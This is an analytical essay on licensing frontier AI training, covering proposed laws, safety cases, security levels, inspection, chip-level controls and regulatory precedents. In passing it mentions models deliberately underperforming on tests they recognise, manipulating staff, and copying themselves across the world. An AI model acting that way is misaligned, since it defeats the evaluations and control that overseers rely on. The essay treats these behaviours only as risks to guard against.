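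Amodei's November outline for legislation, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), falls short of a licence. It has five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside the laboratories, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and measures to pace the frontier. The government could block risky training, and companies would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause as infeasible and undesirable.

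A power to block lets a developer continue unless the government objects, while a licence makes it wait until the government agrees. This difference could shrink in practice if a law made developers submit a risk assessment and wait for a review before each large run, because a careful official could treat the review as an approval. Amodei's plan has grown stricter over the year. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that in June he was asking for the government to have the power to block or deter dangerous deployments.

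The Sanders-Casar bill would permanently ban superintelligence and impose a moratorium on other advanced AI, followed by a permit system. Reports differ on what the permits would cover. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, writes that developers would need federal approval before deploying advanced systems. Wilkins describes credentials that would cover any work on advanced AI, which is much closer to a top-tier licence. He adds that the new department could move the threshold as the technology advanced and would have complete access to the laboratories' computers and buildings. The worst offenders could go to prison for 20 years, and employees could lose the right to work in the industry for ten.

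The superintelligence ban may also apply to current AI. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) argues that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would prohibit. The bill's definition also covers systems that someone could easily modify to match human performance. A court could plausibly apply that to current models, which would leave little for the permit system to license.

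The Associated Press said in September, when Republicans controlled Congress, that the bill was unlikely to pass. Democrats have since won a majority in the next Congress, though Wilkins notes that moderate Democrats may not support the bill. Representative Ro Khanna's planned Human Control Over AI Act is simpler. Stan (2026) reports in *'Civilizational extinction risk'* that it would ban self-improving AI until federal safeguards existed. This would be a moratorium, under which no one could get a licence.

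The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and company leaders signed on 29 September, is not a licence. Reuters reported in December that six companies had agreed to hire auditors under it: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Other companies can train any model without signing. But voluntary standards can become conditions for entering the market. Ball's Hyperdimensional essay points out that large companies might refuse to buy from a laboratory that lacked certification, and that insurers might refuse to cover it. If the federal government also bought AI only from companies that met the accord's standards, a newcomer would face some of the effects of a licensing system with no right to apply for a licence.

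### Protection for incumbents

Regulatory capture happens when a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called Dario Amodei's November plan regulatory capture. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Amodei's proposals were received coolly outside Anthropic.

The charge fits a licence better than it fits Amodei's outline. Evaluators and audits cost money, and a rich company can afford them more easily than a startup. But the proposed wait of 60 to 90 days would mainly hold back whichever company had the strongest model, and Anthropic is one of the leaders. Incumbents have not consistently supported licensing either. OpenAI was among those that proposed licences for the most powerful models in 2023, but its 2026 blueprint would deny CAISI the power to approve or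 block a release and warns against locking the current industry structure into law. That position also suits a company that wants to release its models quickly.

*Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (2023), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the fullest case against licensing. They expected malicious developers to ignore the law, and falling training costs to make those developers impossible to find. Training an image classifier to a fixed standard took 44 times less compute in 2019 than in 2012. They also estimated that Falcon, then one of the best open models, cost less than $1 million to train on 384 chips over 60 days. At the rental prices they cite, the training run would cost between $0.8 million and $2.3 million, so their estimate assumes prices near the low end.

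Measurements since then have mostly strengthened Narayanan and Kapoor's point about cost. A 44-fold fall over seven years is about 1.7-fold a year, while Ho, Denain and colleagues' central estimate for recent language models is sixfold a year. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that licensing would delay the spread of these systems by a few years at most. Supporters of licensing can accept that, because a few years might be enough to learn how to control the systems or to prepare for their spread.

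Narayanan and Kapoor's other objection is that a handful of licensed companies would create risks of their own. When thousands of products run on one model, an attacker who finds a flaw in it can exploit them all. A job applicant rejected by one employer's AI may be rejected everywhere. The companies would decide what chatbots may say to most of the public, and could influence people's opinions. They would also gain influence over policy, since they could dismiss critics as outsiders without experience of the technology. Licensing five companies instead of one would ease the first two problems, because their models would have different flaws. It would do less to limit their political influence, since five companies with a common interest can lobby together.

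Supporters of licensing reply that the market is already concentrated, so a licence would exclude few companies that could otherwise compete. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes regulating only a handful of well-resourced developers because the most serious risks are already concentrated there. But companies can overcome high costs with money and skill, as DeepSeek showed, and they could not overcome a legal cap that way. A licence that made today's concentration permanent would therefore do more harm than one would expect from the present figures.

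Their better reply is that lawmakers can write admission rules that resist capture. If the rules were published, covered only safety, and admitted everyone who met them, a regulator would have few ways to favour its existing licence holders. An expiry date would also help. ARI's plan would lapse after nine years unless Congress renewed it, so the companies that benefited would have to defend it in public. But nine years is a long time in AI, and a law that closed the top tier would need a much earlier review.

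Companies can also capture a regulator through its funding. ControlAI suggests funding the American regulator with fees from the companies it regulates, much as the Food and Drug Administration charges drug makers. That works tolerably when hundreds of companies pay. If three licence holders paid equal fees, revoking one licence would cost the regulator a third of its income, so public funding would be safer for an exclusive scheme.

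Staffing is a harder problem. Ball reports that the administration hired someone with experience at both OpenAI and Anthropic to run CAISI and dismissed him within days. Ball knew of nobody in the administration with frontier AI experience. A regulator that recruits from the licence holders risks sharing their view of what is safe, but without such recruits it may be unable to judge their applications.

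Ball proposes that private auditors certified by the government do the checking, because they can pay higher salaries and buy computing power quickly. At first they would measure each laboratory against its own safety framework, so the companies would largely set the standards used to judge them. He accepts this criticism and expects the standards to improve as the auditors learn. If the laboratories could choose their auditors, however, auditors would have a reason to be lenient to win business. The regulator could remove that incentive by assigning the auditors.

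## Safety, security and inspection conditions

Whoever writes the conditions for a licence must decide how safe a system has to be, how well its developer must protect it and how the laboratory should work. Each condition also needs a way to check that the developer has met it. An outsider can measure a data centre's electricity use without the owner's help, but may have only the developer's word that no test gave a worrying result.

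### The safety case

The regulator ControlAI proposes would have to refuse any system that lacked a safety case. To make one, a developer identifies the ways its system could cause serious harm, works out how each could happen, and gives evidence that its precautions keep the risk below the regulator's limit.

Suppose the harm is that a model helps a novice make a biological weapon. The developer might argue that the model lacks the knowledge to help, and support this with tests. If the model has that knowledge, the developer could argue that safeguards stop the model from sharing it. But anyone who stole the model could remove the safeguards, so the developer would also have to show that its security could prevent theft.

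Scholefield and colleagues report that researchers expect the evidence in safety cases to change over time. For now, a case would probably rely on tests showing that a system lacks a dangerous ability, while later ones might use mathematical proofs. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, and the Centre for the Governance of AI have published a sample case about cyberattacks. The institute warns that tests cannot yet certify that a system is safe. Small changes in the wording of a question can change a model's score, and a model that recognises a test may deliberately do badly.

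A model can be dangerous before its release, so Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse proposes in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* requiring a safety case at four points: before pretraining, after pretraining, before the developer's own staff use the model, and whenever the model gains access to more systems, data or computing power.

Before pretraining there is no model to test, so the developer can only predict the model's capabilities and risks. Belfield suggests that the developer submit these predictions, along with details of its security and its plans for testing. At first, outside assessors might only comment on these documents. Later, the regulator could require developers to get its approval before starting a run, as regulators already do for rocket launches and some dangerous biological experiments.

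### A numerical limit on risk

A safety case has to show that a risk is low enough, so someone has to set a threshold. The usual model is the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's goal for core damage, an accident in which a reactor's fuel overheats and may melt. The goal is an expected frequency below 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year.

An AI regulator that set a yearly limit for each developer would also have to consider how many developers there were. The formula that compared one laboratory with ten also works over several years, if p is each developer's yearly risk and n counts developer-years. Six developers working for ten years make 60 developer-years, which gives these results:

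| Yearly risk per developer | One developer for ten years | Six developers for ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 6% |
| 1 in 100 | 10% | 45% |

If AI developers could meet the nuclear goal, the number of licences would matter little for safety. It would matter a great deal if each developer's yearly risk were 1 in 100. Six developers would each have to reduce that risk to about 1 in 600 to be as safe together as one developer at 1 in 100.

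The formula assumes that accidents at different developers are independent and that the yearly risk never changes. But developers buy the same chips and use similar training methods, so they may share a hidden flaw. If all six always failed together, a yearly risk of 1 in 100 would give a 10% chance of an accident over ten years, the same as for a single developer, but six accidents would happen at once. The yearly risk would probably also rise as models became more capable, and competition might make each of the six less careful than a monopoly would be.

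A regulator could instead limit the total risk from all licence holders. This would address the danger to the public more directly, but each new licence would require existing holders to reduce their own risk. If they did not, the regulator would have a reason to refuse the newcomer, and they would use it to argue against new licences. A fixed limit for each developer is easier to combine with a right of entry, provided the regulator accounts for the likely number of holders when setting it.

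A developer's yearly risk is also hard to estimate. Nuclear engineers can estimate the chance of core damage from long records of how often pumps, valves and power supplies fail, but AI developers have no comparable records. As a statistical rule of thumb, N years without an accident give 95% confidence only that the yearly risk is below about 3/N. If six developers went five years without an accident, that would be 30 developer-years, and the yearly risk per developer could still be as high as 10%. Showing from experience alone that it was below 1 in 10,000 would take 30,000 accident-free developer-years. Any risk figure in an AI safety case will therefore depend heavily on expert judgement.

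The nuclear goal may also be too lenient for AI. Core damage does not always harm the public, because a containment building surrounds the reactor. At Three Mile Island in 1979, about half the core melted but little radioactive material escaped. An AI system that had copied itself to computers around the world would have no comparable barrier. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests different limits for different harms, perhaps with the strictest for an irreversible loss of control.

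### Security levels

A licence would also need to say how well the developer must protect its models from theft. The usual scale, from the American research organisation RAND's report *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), has five security levels, each defined by the attackers it should stop. Level 1 should stop amateurs, Level 2 professionals looking for easy targets, Level 3 criminal syndicates and insiders, Level 4 routine operations by the most capable states, and Level 5 those states' highest-priority operations.

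The researchers interviewed 32 people, including government security specialists, staff at frontier AI companies and two experts on insider threats. They listed 38 ways to steal a model's weights, from guessing passwords to a military takeover of the building, and found that attackers had already used most of them. The experts helped them score, from 1 to 5, how feasible each method was for each kind of attacker. The researchers generally assigned each defensive measure to the lowest security level whose attackers could use the method it was meant to stop. The scores are rough averages of opinion, and the experts disagreed most about what powerful states can do, so levels 4 and 5 are the least certain, though they matter most for a top-tier licence.

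RAND concentrated on weights partly because they are easier to guard than ideas. A frontier model's weights take up terabytes, and few people need to copy them. If all data left a building through a link limited to one megabyte a second, stealing a two-terabyte model would take 23 days, and someone might notice. But an engineer could memorise the model's basic design and walk out with it. A later RAND report proposes five further levels for protecting this kind of know-how, which is spread across documents, conversations and people's heads. A scheme that relies on a compute threshold needs both kinds of protection, because leaked methods would let others build equally capable models with less compute.

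A task force has begun turning Level 5 into a detailed standard covering cyber, physical, insider and supply-chain security, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. The first version, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), has 43 controls in ten groups and concentrates on what takes years to prepare, such as buildings, hardware and staff. Its *Threat Model* section assumes an attack equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion.

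Defending against that would change how a developer works. One proposed control would require staff to move large amounts of data on physical media such as disks instead of over a network. The standard's *Open Questions* acknowledge that this could rule out training one model across several distant sites, unless someone finds a way to secure the connections. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes a Level 5 design for buildings that run finished models. The design divides the system into isolated parts, connects some of them through devices that pass data in only one direction, and uses mathematical proofs to check the rules for communication between them.

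A drafter could tie the required level to a model's capabilities, requiring Level 3 for one class of model and Level 5 for a more dangerous one. Even Level 3 would be demanding. Belfield wrote in 2024 that no company met it. The regulator would also need detailed standards to inspect against. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft written for NIST, the US standards agency, analyzes the threats and gaps. A NIST workshop agenda from July 2026 also included talks on a RAND standard for Level 3 and on the Level 5 standard.

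### Rules inside the laboratory

Staff will usually see a problem before any inspector does, so a licence would also need rules about what they must report and who can act on it. Hastings-Woodhouse gives the most detailed list, seven safety features for a project in which the US government takes over AGI development, but takes no position on whether such a takeover would be wise.

The seven features are a system for passing warnings upwards, rules for pausing work, a board with binding authority, internal audit and risk monitoring, a division that follows rival states and plans for crises, research on verifying international agreements, and a plan for using AI to do AI research. Semi-structured interviews with experts informed the list, but the paper doesn't report how many experts took part or how their answers led to these features. The list is therefore best read as one researcher's informed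 design, with less evidence behind it than RAND's levels.

Private licence holders could adopt most of the features, except the board, crisis planning and research on verification. Crisis planning and verification research are jobs for governments. Hastings-Woodhouse wants Congress to give the board power to approve or refuse each large training run, which would be the regulator's job in a licensing scheme.

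Under the warning system, technical teams would report at regular intervals (such as every quarter), whenever a model showed a listed capability, and whenever "effective compute" had grown by a set amount. Effective compute adjusts a FLOP count for better algorithms, so this trigger becomes outdated less quickly than a fixed threshold. When Hastings-Woodhouse was writing in 2025, OpenAI's policy called for tests at every doubling, Anthropic's at every fourfold increase and Google DeepMind's at every sixfold increase. If a developer's effective compute grew from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶, the doubling rule would produce three reports and each of the others one.

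Urgent warnings would use a separate channel based on CRITIC, the system that American officials use to alert the president to threats. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time that critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to under one. Staff who disagreed with a safety decision could also ask a panel to review it, and someone else could present their case so that they stayed anonymous. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has a similar process for its experts.

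Any member of the technical staff could pause a training run by telling one designated colleague, who would have no contact with the model in case it had learned to manipulate people. Whoever asked for the pause might have to justify it in writing within an hour, and longer pauses would need approval from increasingly senior people, up to the board. Similarly, any worker in a Toyota factory who suspects a fault can pull a cord to stop the production line.

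A saboteur could misuse an employee's power to stop a run, although the need for quick approval limits the damage. Competition would probably be a bigger obstacle in a scheme with several companies, because an employee who stopped a run would be helping the company's rivals. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that a single project can set one standard for pausing without worrying that a less careful competitor will overtake it. To give several licence holders the same assurance, the law would have to set identical pause thresholds for all of them.

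The people who estimate the risk would work separately from those who manage it, since managers under pressure to continue have a reason to want a low estimate. The plan for AI research would include a hard limit on how much AI may speed up the work. If AI made development 30 times faster, people might need to do 30 times as much reviewing to keep up. This limit is sensible but hard to enforce, because even METR, with inside access, was very unsure how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research.

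### Inspectors and the power to stop a run

One researcher's short set of compute-threshold rules from 2023 gives inspectors an unusually strong position. Like the MAGIC plan, it has a Frontier Threshold and a Horizon Threshold. Inspectors from a government or an international body would have to oversee every run between the two while it was under way. They would test the model for dangerous capabilities at several points, using a fixed share of the run's computing budget so that the developer could not leave them with too little computing power. At 5%, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would set aside 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP for testing.

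An inspector could not have any past or present conflict of interest with the developer, although experience of frontier AI would be welcome. The restriction covers only the developer being inspected, so a former OpenAI employee could inspect Anthropic. That would give the regulator more people to hire from, but Anthropic might reasonably object to showing its methods to someone who had worked for a rival.

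Any inspector who saw evidence that the model was becoming too dangerous for the precautions in place could pause the run at once. The developer could appeal, with "due process", for permission to continue, but the rules do not specify who would hear the appeal or how quickly.

Training runs above the Horizon Threshold would be illegal unless a supermajority of an expert board found the safety case convincing and the representatives of all the participating states consented. This comes close to a top-tier licence for a single run. Separating the scientific decision from the political one is a good idea, but requiring every state's consent would let one government block a run that every expert considered safe.

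The rules also specify how to convert between kinds of arithmetic, which most FLOP thresholds do not. An 8-bit multiplication counts as 1 standard FLOP and a 32-bit one as 1.3, so a run of 10²⁴ 32-bit multiplications would count as 1.3 × 10²⁴ standard FLOP. These figures are open to negotiation.

The Conditional AI Safety Treaty, which Scholefield and colleagues recommended in March 2025, would instead have public AI safety institutes test models during development, at intervals the institutes approved. The institutes would have more than the "black-box" access of an ordinary user, who can only type questions and read the answers. An inspector with full "white-box" access can examine the weights, watch the model's internal calculations and retrain it to see what it could do without its safeguards.

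Accredited private firms could separately audit the developer's security and governance. These audits are less likely to require sensitive information about the model. The governance audit would examine how the developer manages risk and whether it has a good safety culture, meaning that its staff give safety the priority it deserves. The IAEA assesses safety culture at nuclear sites by reading documents and interviewing staff.

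If an institute ordered a pause, the governments in the treaty would have to enforce it. The proposal has no appeal procedure. It also has no exemption for an international laboratory, so MAGIC would face the same audits as a company.

National institutes may be able to run the most intrusive tests only on models from their own country, so governments would have to accept one another's results. China seems unlikely to accept an American institute's word that an American model is safe, or the reverse. Scholefield and colleagues suggest that an international institution could inspect sites to reduce suspicion, including through challenge inspections, which a state can request when it suspects cheating, as under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

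Inspectors could also check for secret training runs without seeing a company's data or what its computers were working on. Belfield describes a proposal in which an auditor sends a mathematical challenge to randomly chosen chips. A chip that fails to answer in time may be busy with an undeclared run.

Stopping a training run by mistake would be expensive, because a hundred thousand idle chips, at an assumed rent of $2 an hour each, cost $4.8 million a day. Developers normally save copies of a model as they train it, so they would lose little of the work itself. A licence could extend Hastings-Woodhouse's rule for staff to outside inspectors, so that one inspector could stop a run immediately, but the stop would expire after a day or two unless a technical panel confirmed it. If the panel did confirm it, the developer could go to court while the run stayed on hold. Amodei's proposed evaluators,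 who would work inside the laboratories, would suit this arrangement because they would already know the model and could brief the panel quickly.

### Chips that need several signatures

Inspectors depend on the developer's staff to carry out their orders. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes keeping the training site disconnected from outside networks for security, which rules out a remote off-switch. Under this proposal, even a president's order to stop would have to go through the designated person on site. Engineers have proposed chips that would stop automatically unless an outside authority kept renewing their permission to run.

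One version is offline licensing, which *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes. Each chip has a budget of FLOP and needs a new licence when the budget runs out. Staff can bring the licence in on a disk, so the method also works at a site without an internet connection.

The size of the budget determines how quickly the authority can stop a run. If 100,000 chips each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 12 days, and each chip performs 10²¹ operations. With a budget of 10²⁰ operations per licence, each chip would need a new licence about every 28 hours, so the authority could end the run within that time by refusing to renew. However, a developer with a million of these chips could complete the same run on the first budget alone, so the authority would also need to control how many chips each developer had.

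*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) describes how a chip could recognise a genuine licence. The chip would contain thousands of small security blocks, each controlling a simple but essential operation. A block generates a number that it uses only once and sends it to the authority, which returns a licence signed with a secret key. The block checks the signature and adds to its remaining usage allowance. An old licence won't work because it matches an old number, and a thief who disabled a few blocks would still have a chip that gave wrong results. But anyone who stole the secret key could issue licences.

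Several governments could share control of the signatures. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes chips that would enforce international rules, such as a ban on training above a threshold unless the model passes safety checks. All the approving states would have to sign any change to the rules. Each version would expire after perhaps three months, so that nobody could keep using an old one, but a majority could extend it if the states failed to agree on a replacement.

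For permission to use a chip at all, they instead suggest that a signature from any one of several major states could be enough. Those states would have to act together to disable anyone's chips, which protects companies from a single hostile government. An exclusive scheme could not rely on this rule for top-tier runs, because a government could keep signing for its own developer. The scheme could require one signature for ordinary work and most or all of the signatures for a top-tier run. If a run needs k signatures out of n, n − k + 1 refusals block it. With five approving states and a requirement of four signatures, any two states could stop a run, but no single state could.

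Aarne and Petrie warn that, under shared control, a state that secretly learned to defeat the locks could free its own chips and then refuse to sign for everybody else's. They suggest that letting a majority of the approving states extend existing permissions could prevent this, though a majority could also use that power to keep a dangerous run going.

The technology for approving and checking jobs on chips isn't ready. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates the approval of individual jobs as moderately feasible within two to five years, and notes that approvers might need substantial access to a developer's algorithms to know what they were approving. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) considers on-chip checks the most direct form of verification, since other methods infer from outside what a chip is doing. But it doubts that the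 security features of current and upcoming chips are robust, and a flaw discovered later might mean replacing millions of chips.

A licence written now would have to rely mainly on inspectors and secure buildings. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* requires monitored facilities, which governments could create by converting existing data centres with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents, if these could be made secure enough. Owners of clusters with fewer than 1,000 H100-equivalents would have to move their chips to larger sites but would still own them. This needs no new hardware, but inspectors would have to detect prohibited uses that chips with built-in controls could block.

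### What an outsider can check

Inspectors at a nuclear plant can measure how enriched its uranium is, but permitted and prohibited computations at a data centre leave no physical traces to distinguish them. An inspector can therefore confirm some licence conditions remotely and others only with site access, and must take some facts on trust.

| Condition | Checkable from a distance | Checkable with access | Rests on the developer's word |
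|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the training run | Electricity use, chip sales, cloud providers' records | Computer logs and chip counts | Whether the training data came from another model |
| Safety case | Very little | Test results, by repeating the tests | Whether it left out unfavourable results |
| Risk limit | The arithmetic | The assumptions behind the estimate | Whether staff privately expect a higher risk |
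| Security of the weights | Some network weaknesses, through simulated attacks | Buildings, hardware and staff vetting | Whether it has reported every breach |
| Secrecy of methods | Almost nothing | Rules on who may see what | What former staff have told others |
| Employees' power to pause | Very little | Drills, records and interviews | Whether managers quietly discourage its use |
| Obedience to a stop order | A fall in electricity use | Idle chips | Whether a copy of the model is running elsewhere |

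Scholefield and colleagues rank customs and financial records as the most feasible way to verify an agreement, followed by remote sensing, inspections and then hardware mechanisms. But none of the first three can show whether a model is safe. A regulator that relied on them could effectively keep unlicensed developers out of the top tier and still know little about the systems its licence holders were building.

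Employees are often the only people who could contradict a developer's claims. US law protects government contractors who report a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, but an engineer worried about an AI system may be unable to prove that the danger is specific. One proposal that Hastings-Woodhouse discusses would protect anyone who reasonably believed that speaking out would make a catastrophe less likely. A licence could include the same protection and heavy penalties for a developer that gave inspectors false information.

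## How to tell a licence from a ban

When a law's title does not settle whether it is a licensing law or a ban, German administrative lawyers ask what happens to an applicant who has met all its requirements.

### Two kinds of prohibition

Many German laws forbid an activity until an authority permits it. Lawyers call this a *Verbot mit Erlaubnisvorbehalt*, or a ban subject to permission, and the textbook example is building a house. Legislators don't object to houses and require a permit only so that officials can check the plans before building starts. If the plans break no rule, the authority must issue the permit, and a court can order it to do so. Schreiber's *Das Regelungsmodell der Genehmigung im integrierten Umweltschutz* applies the doctrine to environmental permits, with special attention to the EU's 1996 directive on pollution.

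Other German laws forbid an activity because legislators think it harmful, and allow only exceptions. Under the Narcotics Act, the federal drug agency may permit work with LSD only in exceptional cases, for science or another public interest. Even a chemist with a secure laboratory and a clean record has no right to that permission. If the agency refuses, a court will check that it considered the relevant facts and used its discretion properly, but will not normally order it to grant permission.

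Exceptions of this kind can also soften a new ban for people who have already invested. A letter from the economics ministry of the German state of Baden-Württemberg quotes a court's account of Berlin's rules on gambling arcades, which forbid several arcades in one complex. Owners who had invested before the rules took effect could apply for a temporary hardship exemption, and officials would weigh their interests against the protection of gamblers and young people. An AI company that had just built an enormous data centre when the top tier closed might ask for something similar, but it would get only time to wind down, not a licence to carry on.

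Nuclear power falls between the examples of the house and LSD. Under Germany's Atomic Energy Act, the authorities may license a reactor only if the applicant takes every precaution that current science and technology make necessary. Reviewing this rule in *Kalkar Case 1* (1978), the Federal Constitutional Court (BVerfG) accepted that the authorities could keep some discretion to refuse even an applicant who met the conditions, because the dangers were unusual. If science showed that a precaution was necessary and engineers could not yet provide it, the authorities had to refuse the licence. But the court also held that the law need not exclude all risk with absolute certainty, since that standard would rule out nearly every technology.

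An AI law could adopt the same two rules. A developer that could not provide a necessary safeguard would get no licence, however hard it had tried, but it would not have to prove that an accident was impossible. The MAGIC plan requires provable safety, which is stricter than the German court thought reasonable for a reactor, though an escaped AI system might do more harm.

The case concerned a fast breeder reactor at Kalkar, near the Dutch border, which had received its first partial construction permit in December 1972. The reactor was finished in the mid-1980s, but the state government withheld the last permission it needed to operate. The federal government abandoned the project in 1991, after it had cost about 7 billion marks. An amusement park now occupies the site. The owners never ran the reactor, even though they had a series of permits and a law that the country's highest court had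 upheld.

### Six questions

The German distinction concerns what an applicant can demand in law. Kalkar is a reason to ask about practice as well. These questions cover both:

- Does a developer that meets the conditions have a right to a licence?
- Can a developer meet the conditions by means that already exist?
- Must the authority decide by a set date?
- Can a refused applicant appeal to someone independent?
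- Has the authority ever licensed anyone?
- Is anybody still working in the tier?

If a scheme gives developers a right to a licence but sets conditions that no existing method can meet, it is a de facto ban, at least until someone invents a method that can. If the conditions are achievable but the authority has no deadline for deciding, it can impose a ban by not answering applications. If nobody has a right to a licence but one organisation is working above the capability threshold, the scheme is a monopoly. Whether today's AI developers could meet plausible conditions is an empirical question that needs separate treatment. The other questions can mostly be answered by reading the law and looking at the regulator's record.

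A short record can mislead. Suppose n applicants have applied, the authority has refused them all, and each application had the same independent chance of success. The highest chance that still fits those refusals, at the usual 95% level of confidence, is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The Civil Aeronautics Board turned away 79 airline applications. With that many refusals and no approvals, the chance of approval was under 4% (at 95% confidence), so people could tell that the market was closed without reading the law. With only three refusals, the same upper limit is 63%. An exclusive scheme for AI might receive only three applications in its first few years, and a regulator that refused all three might still be willing to approve most applicants. An outsider would need to read the reasons for each refusal. A regulator that has refused nobody is not necessarily open either, because companies that expect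 a refusal may never apply.

The answers also depend on who is asking. The same scheme can be a licence for one organisation and a ban for another.

### Smallpox: two laboratories

The World Health Organization (WHO) declared smallpox eradicated in May 1980. Two years earlier the virus had killed Janet Parker, a photographer who worked above a smallpox laboratory at Birmingham's medical school in England. Dozens of laboratories had held samples in the 1970s. The WHO persuaded them to destroy the virus or hand it over, and by 1984 only two still officially had it: the Centers for Disease Control in Atlanta and an institute in Moscow. Russia moved its collection to Vector, a laboratory in Siberia, in 1994. Atlanta has about 450 samples and Vector about 120.

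A third laboratory has nowhere to apply, no published conditions to meet and no decision to appeal against. Atlanta and Vector got their position because each belonged to a superpower with an established collection, and nobody compared them with other candidates on safety.

Even they need a WHO committee to approve their research projects, and WHO teams inspect them about every two years. In 1996 the World Health Assembly, where WHO's member states vote, set June 1999 as the date for destroying the last stocks. It then postponed the destruction so that research could continue, and has argued about it ever since. As part of that research, scientists tested the drug tecovirimat against live smallpox virus, and American regulators approved it in 2018.

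The regime is therefore a provisional licence for two laboratories and a ban for all the others. It depends on the consent of the United States and Russia, because the assembly cannot make either country destroy its samples. An international AI laboratory hosted by a great power would similarly depend on its host's consent.

The ban on everyone else has held fairly well, with some gaps. In 2014, staff clearing a cold room on the campus of the National Institutes of Health in Maryland found forgotten vials of smallpox from the 1950s, two of which contained virus that could still grow. Canadian scientists assembled horsepox, a related virus, from DNA they had ordered by post for about $100,000, and published their work in 2018. Keeping the samples in two buildings did not stop others from learning to make the virus, just as a monopoly on large training runs would not stop better algorithms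 from spreading. Smallpox is easier to restrict than AI because almost nobody can make money from it.

### Chemical weapons: one small facility per state

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1997 and has 193 member states, bans chemical weapons for everyone. But armies need small amounts of nerve agent to test gas masks and detectors, and some of the chemicals it lists have medical uses. The convention therefore makes an exception for Schedule 1 chemicals, its most restricted group, which includes sarin and VX.

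A member state may run a "single small-scale facility" to make Schedule 1 chemicals. No reaction vessel there may hold more than 100 litres, and the state may have no more than one tonne of these chemicals in total at any time. By comparison, members declared about 72,300 tonnes of chemical weapons and finished destroying them in July 2023. A state may also approve a second site to make up to 10 kilograms a year for protective purposes, and other laboratories to make similar amounts for research or medicine. Laboratories that make less than 100 grams a year for research or medicine do not need approval.

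A state needs nobody's permission to use this exception. It gives the convention's inspectors 180 days' notice before a new facility opens, and then accepts inspections. The conditions are set in litres and kilograms, so any competent chemist can meet them and any inspector can check them. This puts the state in a much better position than a licence applicant. A private company is worse off, because its government decides who runs the facility and the convention gives the company no right to run it. States have declared fewer than 30 Schedule 1 facilities, so most governments evidently see no need for one.

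It would probably be a mistake to copy this by allowing each country one top-tier AI developer. A tonne of nerve agent could kill a great many people but is far too little for a large war, so the limit keeps the permitted activity much smaller than the forbidden one. A national AI developer would be doing the dangerous activity at full scale, and a single stolen model can run anywhere. The convention is a better precedent for a narrow exemption, such as letting researchers use a fixed amount of computing above the line to test safety methods.

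### Modified crops: a ban by delay

In the late 1990s the European Union had a working approval system for genetically modified crops. A company applied to one national authority, which assessed the product. If other governments objected, the EU's members voted, and the Commission could decide if the vote was inconclusive. The system had approved a number of products by October 1998, but it approved no more until May 2004.

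In June 1999 five governments (Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg) announced that they would block new EU approvals of genetically modified products until the EU had rules for labelling and tracing them. Applications then stalled at various stages, although no law had suspended approvals. The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 2003, and a WTO panel ruled in 2006 that the EU had operated a general de facto moratorium from June 1999 until at least August 2003, when the panel was set up.

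The panel looked at the overall pattern, including statements by European commissioners who had used the word "moratorium", and examined 27 individual applications. It found undue delay in 24 of them. The EU broke the rules by not completing the approval procedure, and the panel did not accept that gaps in the EU's own legislation justified waiting. The panel did not decide whether the crops were safe or whether the EU was entitled to require approval. The EU could have refused a product on the basis of a proper risk assessment without breaking the rules.

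This precedent is the most useful one for spotting a de facto ban, because the system looked sound on paper. Companies could apply for approval, EU scientific committees had given some of the products favourable opinions, and the law set deadlines for several steps. But nothing happened when the authorities missed those deadlines. An AI regulator could stall in the same way by asking for one more evaluation each time, and it could do so in good faith, since the science of testing keeps changing.

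Remedies were also slow and weak. The WTO ruling came seven years after the moratorium began. Ho, Denain and colleagues estimated that better algorithms cut the computation needed to train an equivalent model sixfold each year. At that rate, by the time an AI applicant had waited seven years, anyone could train an equivalent model with a tiny fraction of the computation. Winning in court also does not guarantee a licence. The seed company Pioneer applied in 2001 to sell a type of maize for planting in Europe, and in 2013 an EU court ruled that the Commission had unlawfully failed to act on the application. The Commission then proposed approval. Nineteen of the 28 governments opposed the proposal in February 2014, too few to defeat it under the voting rules, but the Commission did not go ahead.

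### Reactors: a licence that few people use

American reactor licensing passes most of the formal tests. The law requires the regulator to license qualified applicants, and applicants can challenge refusals. In January 1984 a licensing board refused an operating licence to the Byron plant in Illinois because it doubted the plant's quality control. An appeal board reopened the case, and the plant had its licence by early 1985. The weak point has been slow decisions. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission took nearly four years to approve two new reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, and an executive order of May 2025 set an 18-month deadline for deciding such applications.

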